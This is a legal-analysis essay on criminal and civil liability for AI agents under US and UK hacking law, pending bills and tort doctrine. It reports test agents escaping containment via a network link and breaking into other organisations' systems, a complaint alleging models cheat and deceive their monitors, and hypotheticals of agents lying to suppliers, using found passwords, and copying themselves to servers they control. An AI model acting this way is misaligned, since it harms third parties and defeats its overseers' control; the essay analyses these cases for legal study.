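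The statute's history widens the gap. In 1986 Congress changed the state of mind required for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", to avoid punishing people who stumbled into someone else's files. The Senate committee explained that the act had to be the person's conscious objective. The Justice Department's charging policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Based on what OpenAI has disclosed, no one there was aware of the intrusion when it began.

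A prosecutor would have difficulty using the agents' own purpose to supply the missing intent, because corporate attribution starts from an employee's state of mind and *Sandstrom* prevents a judge from telling jurors to presume an element of the crime. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

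### Reckless damage

The Act has a separate offence for a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues see a plausible case under this offence, suggesting that a prosecutor could call it reckless to task highly capable models with exploiting software flaws while their safeguards are off and they have a limited connection to the outside world.

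The offence requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must be intentional. A company that never meant to access anyone's computer has not committed the offence, however reckless it was in letting its agents escape. The Act also has a lesser offence that requires no particular state of mind about the damage, and it too requires intentional access. Recklessness about the damage would therefore be enough to convict OpenAI only if a court could treat the agents' purpose as the company's own.

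The prosecution might also have trouble proving "damage", which the Act defines as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace its credentials and hire outside investigators, according to Above the Law. The cost of this work counts as "loss", which matters in a civil claim, but the prosecution would still have to show that the agents had caused damage as the Act defines it.

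Whether a company was reckless depends on which safeguard it removed. Above the Law compares the test to a crash test and points out that companies routinely remove a model's refusals to measure how dangerous it is. Testing a model that refuses every hacking task shows little about what a less scrupulous user could get it to do. Removing the refusals is therefore easy to justify if the test environment can contain a model without them.

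The containment is easier to criticise. Mishcon de Reya explain that the link to the outside existed only so that the models could download software libraries. OpenAI could have copied a fixed set of libraries into the environment beforehand, which would have been less convenient but would have removed the way out. This supports an argument that OpenAI was careless. To establish recklessness, a prosecutor would also have to prove that someone at the company noticed the risk of an escape and went ahead anyway.

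Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to remove a safeguard, with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It can also help the prosecution. Writing "the models may get out through this link" in a memo proves that the author had noticed the risk, and the company must then show that taking it was justified. The memo is much more useful to the defence if it also describes the steps taken to reduce the risk.

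### After the first incident

A company that ran the same test today would find it harder to plead ignorance, according to Mishcon de Reya and Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company could say it had not known what its agents might do. After several intrusions, Kajunju thinks, another one would be "at a minimum knowing".

This argument is good for recklessness but weaker for intent. Suppose a company expects one test run in 1,000 to end in a break-in and plans 5,000 runs. The chance of at least one break-in is over 99 per cent, so the company knows that an intrusion is practically certain, which would amount to knowledge under the Model Penal Code. But the Act no longer uses "knowingly" for access, and an intrusion is not the conscious objective of a company that would pay a great deal to prevent it.

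A prosecutor would also need to establish when OpenAI learned of each incident, because the number of incidents alone does not prove what the company knew. OpenAI disclosed in September that its models had accessed Australian government systems, but the breach of an Australian health data portal took place in June. OpenAI could have taken warning from that breach before July only if someone there knew about it at the time.

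By August, OpenAI certainly had notice. That month a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to the company about the Hugging Face intrusion, demanding transparency and accountability, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 21 August. If a similar escape happened later through a similar link, the company would find it very hard to argue that nobody had thought of the risk.

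### The British Computer Misuse Act

Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if he causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, the access is unauthorised, and he knows that it is. Causing a computer to perform a function is broader than accessing a system. A company that starts an AI agent plainly does the former, so an English court would have less need to decide whether the agent, the developer or the user entered the system.

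The mental element is at least as demanding as in the United States. Mishcon de Reya conclude that section 1 would not seem to cover OpenAI's conduct, because nobody intended to secure unauthorised access. They see a possible gap in the law where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of causing serious harm online.

Section 3 of the Act covers a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that the act is unauthorised, and either intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. As in the US statute, recklessness about the harm is enough only if the person also has a guilty state of mind about the intrusion. Even if an English court treated the agents' acts as OpenAI's, a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody at OpenAI knew of them.

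### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced a bill to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Murphy said that executives could face prison if their companies' agents caused damage. The bill was still pending in late November, when Lopez wrote about it.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a US bill with separate rules for developers and operators of AI agents. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards against it in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both.

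The rule for developers replaces intent with negligence. A prosecutor would have to show that the developer knew or should have known what the agent could do, but not that anyone wanted or even foresaw an intrusion. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might be able to hack, since it was testing them for that ability. The trial would be about whether the link to the outside and the monitoring of it were reasonable.

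The rule for operators is less clear. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, describes it as covering operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. On that reading, the operator only has to know that it is running the agent, and the agent must be reckless. Courts would then have to ascribe a state of mind to software, presumably by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have consciously taken a risk. On 葉's reading, the operator must also know what the agent will do, which very few operators would. The choice between these readings could decide most cases brought against operators.

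The table compares the bill with the existing offences.

| Offence | State of mind about the intrusion | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| US Act, obtaining information | Intention to access | None |
| US Act, reckless damage | Intention to access | Recklessness |
| US Act, lesser damage offence | Intention to access | None |
| UK Act, section 1 | Intention to secure access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | None |
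| UK Act, section 3 | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness |
| Bill, developers | None, if the developer should have known the agent could hack | Failure to take reasonable care |

For civil claims, the rule for developers would reverse an earlier choice by Congress. The current Act lets victims of a violation sue but expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might rely on recklessness or foreseeability. A victim who argues only that OpenAI should have designed its agents or its test environment better would face this exclusion, and would also have to prove intentional access.

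A stronger objection is that an executive could go to prison for a mistake that would normally lead only to damages, if failing to provide "reasonable safeguards" means ordinary civil negligence rather than the gross negligence that the Model Penal Code requires. When Hawley first described his plans in late September, he spoke of making AI companies liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness would be much easier to defend in a criminal statute, while negligence suits the civil part of the bill.

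The phrase "should have known" still has an advantage over requiring actual knowledge, which would let a developer protect itself by never testing whether its agents can hack. Under the bill, as reported, a developer could be guilty whether it skipped the tests or ran them carelessly.

Suppose that the purchasing agent, instead of inventing an offer, finds a password in an old email and uses it to read the supplier's internal price list. If the agent works through the employee's browser, the reasoning in the Perplexity case suggests that the employee "accessed" the supplier's system. But he only asked the agent to cut costs and didn't know about the password, so he has not committed the existing offence. Neither has anyone at the deployer or the developer. Under the bill, however, a prosecutor could charge the developer if it should have known that its agent might use passwords it found,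 and if it had no reasonable safeguard against this.

### Investigations and lawsuits so far

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. Cohen and colleagues think the order and the July incidents together expose companies to new risks. The order may make prosecutors more interested in these cases, but it cannot change what they have to prove. It targets people who use AI to break into computers illegally, so it raises the same problem of intent as the statute.

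According to Mills, no one had brought criminal charges by mid-October. The most important case since then is civil. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the public. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from its risky practices.

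Bonta's complaint describes the models in terms of intent, alleging that they cheat, hide their misbehaviour and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. But none of the claims, as reported, depends on what the models intended. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability helps a claim about endangering the public, but it would not be enough for a conviction under the hacking statute.

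OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July. The first argument may persuade a court that OpenAI is no worse than its competitors, but it also makes it harder for any of them to claim, after another intrusion, that the danger was unknown.

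### Who could be guilty

Scholars considered these problems long before the 2026 intrusions. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy set out three models of liability that writers still use.

The first model applies the rule on innocent agents to a person who uses an AI system to commit a crime. It does not cover OpenAI, because nobody there wanted the intrusion.

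Hallevy's second model concerns crimes that a programmer or user did not plan but should have foreseen as a natural and probable consequence. If he was merely negligent, he is guilty only of an offence for which negligence is enough. If he was already using the system for one crime and it committed another, Hallevy would hold him responsible for both, so a man whose robot kills a guard during a bank robbery would be guilty of the killing. OpenAI was running a lawful test, so only the negligence rule could apply. The US hacking statute has no offence based on negligence alone, though the Hawley–Murphy bill would create one.

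The third model holds the AI system itself guilty. Hallevy argues that software can satisfy the mental elements of many crimes if it takes in information and acts towards a goal. He adds that a court could punish it by deleting it or taking it out of service. OpenAI's agents would be strong candidates for conviction under this model. But a conviction would not compensate Hugging Face, and it would do little to deter OpenAI, which can replace a deleted copy in minutes unless the sentence covers the whole AI model.

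Ryan Abbott, who proposed the "reasonable computer", examined the third model with Alexander Sarch in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focus mainly on crimes that cannot be traced to any human wrongdoer. They see some benefits in convicting the AI system, since a conviction would express society's condemnation to the victims, and the risk of losing a valuable system would give developers a reason to be careful. They also think the objection that an AI system has no guilty mind is less conclusive than it seems. A legislature could attribute a human's state of mind to the system, as the law does with companies, or create strict liability offences, and some systems might have states that function like intentions.

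They nevertheless oppose punishing AI systems. Conviction would probably require some form of legal personhood, which could lead to demands for rights, and other measures could bring the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. They prefer wider civil liability and modest new offences for people who are careless in developing or using AI. The Hawley–Murphy rule for developers is similar, though its reported wording could go well beyond a modest offence. Their conclusion still looks right after the Hugging Face intrusion. The company was easy to identify and can pay, and a trial of the agents would add only a finding about the agents' purpose, which nobody seriously disputes.

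A proposal that Forkast describes goes much further than theirs. It would apply Florida's law on aiding and abetting to AI systems, and courts would judge the systems by their words and actions. Liability would extend to a system's owners, controllers and distributors, and to those who profit from it. The proposal therefore ascribes intent to the system and transfers that intent to an extremely broad group of people. A shop that sold the software could be guilty of a crime because of a conversation it never knew about, whereas someone who helps a human criminal is normally guilty only if he meant to help.

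Some crimes would be harder to trace to a company. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers an AI agent that plans a crime and hires people to carry it out, some of whom may not realise what they are doing. An agent might, for example, pay an unwitting courier to collect an envelope containing a stolen access card. The courier is as innocent as the child in *R v Michael*, but software sent him. Ascribing a criminal purpose to the agent would explain why the courier is innocent, but it would not identify anyone to convict. If the courier looks inside, understands the plan and delivers the card anyway, he is guilty because of his own state of mind.

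Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent that has copied itself to a rented server and pays for it from a cryptocurrency wallet that only the agent controls. Nobody has documented such a system, but if one existed, there could be no principal to sue or executive to prosecute. This is the strongest argument for proceeding against the software directly. But the authorities would mainly need to shut down the server and seize the money, and US law already allows forfeiture proceedings against property itself, without convicting its owner.

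## What ascribed intent adds to negligence and strict liability

Classing a harm as intended changes which claims a victim can bring, how much the defendant owes, and whether an insurer will pay. These effects can give courts a reason to ascribe intentions to software even when other rules would compensate the victim equally well, as when a supplier could win the same 40,000 dollars for negligence or deceit.

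### What changes when harm counts as intended

Victims can bring some claims, such as deceit, only if they can prove intent or something close to it. This matters most for purely financial losses, because American courts often refuse damages for such losses when carelessness caused them, except for some careless misstatements. The supplier lost only money, so if it can't sue for deceit, it might have no claim. If the purchasing agent's records show that the agent invented the rival's offer, the supplier should be able to rely on an ascribed intention to sue for deceit, because it has lost as much as if a human buyer had lied and the manufacturer has kept the discount.

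Intent also generally removes the defence that the victim was partly at fault. If a court in a negligence case decides that the supplier was 25 per cent at fault for not asking to see the offer, the supplier gets only 30,000 dollars. In deceit, that defence generally fails because a liar should not be able to blame the victim for believing the lie. It is reasonable for an ascribed intention to have the same effect, at least up to the amount that the company gained from the lie.

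Wider causation is harder to justify. A careless defendant normally pays only for the kinds of loss he could have foreseen, whereas in English law a fraudster pays for all the loss his fraud directly causes. Suppose the missing 40,000 dollars makes the supplier default on a loan, and it loses machinery worth 300,000. A manufacturer whose staff knew nothing has good grounds to object to paying for the machinery, unlike someone who set out to deceive the supplier. The rule would also contradict its own basis if combined with the presumption that an agent intends foreseeable results, because a court would ascribe the intention on the ground that some harm was foreseeable, then use it to charge the company for harm that was not.

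English law already does something similar to some extent. The Misrepresentation Act makes a party that had no reasonable grounds for a false statement liable as if it had been fraudulent. In *Royscot Trust v Rogerson* (1991), the Court of Appeal read those words literally and held that such a party must pay damages calculated as they would be for fraud, even if it was honest. Under that decision, which many lawyers have criticised, the supplier might recover the value of the machinery too.

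Punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, should require real fault by a person. California allows them against a company for an employee's fraud only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault, for example by approving the fraud. It would be odd for a company to owe more when a court ascribes fraud to its AI agent than when a human clerk actually commits fraud.

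Losing insurance coverage can hurt the victim more than the company. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended, and some states forbid insurers to cover it. Suppose an agent causes a $1 million loss, and its deployer has a $1 million policy but only $100,000 of its own. If the deployer was negligent, the victim can recover the full $1 million. If a court treats the agent's intention as the deployer's own, the insurer may refuse to pay, leaving the victim with $100,000. Employers can often insure against deliberate wrongs by their staff, and the same approach would suit AI agents.

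In US bankruptcy law, an individual's debts for fraud and for wilful and malicious injury can survive when other debts are discharged. In *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a woman still owed a debt for fraud her business partner had committed when they sold a house, although she had not known about it. A self-employed trader could likewise still owe a debt after bankruptcy if a court charged him with his AI purchasing agent's fraud. That result is too harsh for someone who was at most careless, but *Bartenwerfer* suggests it could follow automatically. A legislature that adopts ascribed intent should therefore state which consequences come with it.

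### A harm that leads to liability one time in four

There is an argument for higher damages that does not depend on blame. If a company causes a harm of 1 million dollars but has to pay for such harms only one time in four, ordinary damages cost it an average of 250,000 dollars per harm. To make the average payment equal the harm, damages must be

1 million ÷ 0.25 = 4 million dollars

Harms caused by AI agents may often go uncompensated, because many victims will never learn that a message was false or that software wrote it.

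Suppose an agent has an 8 per cent chance of causing such a harm in a year, and a safeguard that costs 45,000 dollars would reduce the chance to 2 per cent. The safeguard would prevent an average of 60,000 dollars of harm a year, so a careful company would buy it, and a company that did so would not be negligent. Half the harms come from lies by the agent and half from honest mistakes. The table shows the company's average yearly cost, including the safeguard where it buys one.

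| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | The cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, damages of 1 million | 20,000 | 45,000 | Skip it |
| Strict liability, damages of 1 million | 20,000 | 50,000 | Skip it |
| Negligence, damages of 4 million | 80,000 | 45,000 | Buy it |
| Strict liability, damages of 4 million | 80,000 | 65,000 | Buy it |
| Ascribed intent, 4 million for lies, with negligence and 1 million for mistakes | 50,000 | 55,000 | Skip it |

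In this example, the size of the damages matters more than the choice between negligence and strict liability. Ascribing intent and adding punitive damages fails because it raises the damages for lies but leaves the damages for mistakes too low.

Tying extra damages to intent would work better if lies were harder to discover than mistakes. If every victim of a mistake recovered damages but victims of lies had only a one-in-four chance of recovering, the last row would become 80,000 dollars without the safeguard and 55,000 with it, so the company would buy the safeguard. This is the best economic argument for tying extra damages to intent, since liars try to avoid discovery. But a court could tie them directly to concealment or to the chance of escaping liability, without deciding what the agent intended.

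The rules also affect whether a company uses the agent. Suppose the agent earns the company 60,000 dollars a year before these costs. With damages of 4 million, the company makes 15,000 under negligence but loses 5,000 under strict liability, so it drops the agent. Dropping it is right if nobody else benefits, because the safeguard and the remaining harm together cost 65,000. If customers also gain 20,000 dollars that the company cannot charge for, the agent is worth 80,000 and strict liability has stopped a useful service. Ascribed intent would have the same drawback to the extent that it made careful companies pay.

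US constitutional law limits such a multiplier. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. The punitive part here is three times the compensation, but it would have to be nineteen times if victims succeeded only one time in twenty. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, which is close to what the extra 3 million dollars does. Any multiplier also adds little deterrence once the damages exceed what the company could pay.

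### A bill that deems the deployer to have intent

Section 7 of the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*, a 2023 U.S. Senate bill, would have ascribed intent directly to deployers. Anyone who deployed an AI model would have been treated as meeting the state-of-mind requirements of federal securities law for everything the model did. These requirements include *scienter*, the guilty knowledge that securities fraud requires. Deployers would have escaped liability if they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the conduct, such as enforcing suitable written policies.

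This clause makes it unnecessary to determine what the agent intended or to have a rule that transfers its intention to a company. In practice it resembles Ayres and Balkin's duty of reasonableness, though the deployer would probably have to prove that it took care.

The label is a problem, however. If an agent misread a table and overstated a firm's profits to investors, a deployer with poor controls would count as having had fraudulent intent, although a human who made the same mistake would have been careless at most. The clause also did not distinguish civil from criminal cases, so a prosecutor who used it to establish a guilty mind would probably face the objection in *Sandstrom*.

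The 2023 bill never became law. Its sponsors, Mark Warner and John Kennedy, introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), on 6 August, and it went to the banking committee. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *FAIRR Act*, the new version would give the Securities and Exchange Commission 180 days to write rules on matters such as testing, monitoring and human oversight of AI, and would make clear that using AI does not excuse a violation. The summary mentions no clause that deems deployers to have intent, so the sponsors may have dropped it.

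### Treating the agent as a product

Liability under the *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would depend little on state of mind. A victim could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or, under strict liability, a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous.

In a statement published in his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. Parents can sue the maker if the car breaks and injures a child, and he asked why AI should be different. The comparison works well for a chatbot that harms a child, but less well for the purchasing agent. A broken toy car doesn't do what its user wanted, but an agent that lies to get a discount arguably does. The court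 would have to decide that an agent that deceives suppliers is defective even if it saves its users money.

Once a court accepted this, the supplier would have a promising claim. The bill covers financial injury, and the supplier could argue that a reasonable alternative design would have checked the sources of factual claims. It would not matter whether the agent had lied or misread an old price list. When nobody can explain what a model did, the bill lets a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause. It also forbids developers to limit their liability unreasonably in contracts with deployers, so the 1,000 dollar cap in the earlier example might not hold.

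The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, but a victim who alleges a defective design must still show that a better one would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it, or if the victim cannot obtain compensation from the developer. A deployer that failed to check its agent's emails would therefore usually escape liability, even though it might have been able to prevent the harm most cheaply.

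Bexis (2025), writing on the Drug and Device Law blog, criticises the bill for building a federal framework on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. The bill's list of remedies does not mention punitive damages, so it offers victims no obvious way to correct for harms that escape liability. The bill had not moved beyond introduction by late August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, a state bill with a similar scheme, followed in February 2026.

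### Texas requires a human aim

A Texas law in force since 1 January 2026 takes the opposite approach. Baker Botts' *Texas Enacts Responsible AI Governance Act* explains that an earlier proposal would have imposed sweeping requirements like those of the EU's AI Act, but that the version the governor signed in June 2025 prohibits specific practices and depends on intent.

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also prohibits developing or deploying one with intent to discriminate unlawfully, though a worse outcome for a protected group does not by itself prove that intent. Another provision applies only if the developer's or deployer's "sole intent" is for the system to infringe someone's constitutional rights.

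Even presuming that an agent intends all the foreseeable results of its actions could not satisfy that last test. Those results would include useful ones, such as answering questions or making a profit, so no single result could be the agent's sole aim. The other provisions look easier to satisfy by ascribing intent to the agent, but they are most naturally read as concerning the aims of the system's developers or deployers.

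Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, so victims cannot sue under it. A company has 60 days after notice to fix a violation before he can sue. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot. A company is also protected if it discovers a violation through its own testing. This gives companies a reason to test, whereas rules that depend on what a company knew can discourage testing.

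In October 2026 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His office alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and had helped mass shooters (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The AI law names these kinds of harm, but *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes only two counts, under the state's consumer protection law and its law on children's online safety.

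The intent requirement may explain the choice. Paxton's office accused OpenAI of pursuing profit "despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT", and a company can know of a danger without intending it. The waiting period may have been another reason. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June, claims negligence and strict liability as well as fraudulent misrepresentation, so it does not depend entirely on proving intent.

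Congress could still override part of the Texas law. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from June that would temporarily displace state laws regulating AI models.

### Foreseeability, strict liability and personhood

Courts could also relax the foreseeability requirement in negligence instead of ascribing intent. They would ask only whether the deployer should have predicted some kind of dishonesty from an agent told to cut costs, and would hold the deployer liable if it had taken no reasonable precaution against dishonesty in general. But the risk must be described specifically enough for a company to know which precautions to take. Any company can predict that its software will sometimes cause "harm", which is too general to help.

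Strict liability removes the argument about precautions. It also makes a company consider whether to use an agent at all, a choice that Ayres and Balkin think the law should regulate. Making deployers liable helps victims, who usually know which company they dealt with, though developers are better placed to fix a fault. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) cites Renee Henson's proposal to treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. That treatment could suit an internet-connected test of hacking agents, but is excessive for software that negotiates discounts.

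Herbosch would make narrower changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American product law generally imposes strict liability. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, makes the selection of training data part of a product's design, and Bexis notes that the Act has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Someone harmed by bad data who sued over the design would therefore have to show that the risk was foreseeable and, normally, that a better design was available. Herbosch also warns that AI can benefit people who don't pay for it. As in the example above, strict liability could stop a useful service in that situation.

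Legal personhood for AI would provide the wrongdoer that vicarious liability requires. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates to organise liability among people, from natural persons, whom it recognises because of what they are. They argue that treating every future AI system as an object could make the law incoherent, for example if people wanted to marry robot companions or leave them an inheritance. Only fictional personhood matters for the supplier's liability, because the problem there is finding someone to pay.

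Mukherjee and Chang raise the main objection to personhood, which is that it would shield the humans by leaving victims to sue an agent with no money. A legislature could avoid this by requiring insurance or by keeping the manufacturer liable, just as employers are liable for their staff, who are also legal persons. But O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving the agent a legal duty without personhood. This could let the law treat the agent as the wrongdoer just as well, and would not raise the question of what rights the agent should have.

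### Whether ordinary fault rules are enough

Herbosch argues that concern about AI exaggerates how new its problems are, and that tort law needs refinement in places but no overhaul. For example, doubts about whether an AI system caused a harm resemble those in medical malpractice cases where a patient might have done badly even with proper treatment, and courts have found ways to deal with those. This argument is persuasive for physical injuries, where negligence and product liability already provide most of the compensation and victims rarely need to prove intent.

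One argument for ascribing intent is that negligence law cannot enforce a rule that applies only to intentional conduct. US copyright law, for example, normally caps statutory damages at 30,000 dollars per work but raises the cap to 150,000 for wilful infringement. If an agent copies 100 works without any human knowing, the maximum is 3 million dollars instead of 15 million. A company that wanted the copies could therefore save up to 12 million dollars by leaving the decision to software, as long as nobody could prove that the company wanted them.

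Legislatures can amend rules that require intent one at a time, by adding a version based on carelessness. The AI Agent Accountability Act would do this for hacking by developers' agents, whereas California's AB 316 removes a defence and leaves the requirement of intent in place. For false statements in bargaining, a statute could make any company that lets an AI agent negotiate in its name repay what it gains from the agent's untrue claims. The manufacturer would then return 40,000 dollars to the supplier whether the agent had lied or misread a price list, with no effect on the manufacturer's insurance or reputation for honesty. Until a legislature passes such a rule, an American supplier without a negligence claim may need a court to ascribe the lie to the agent.
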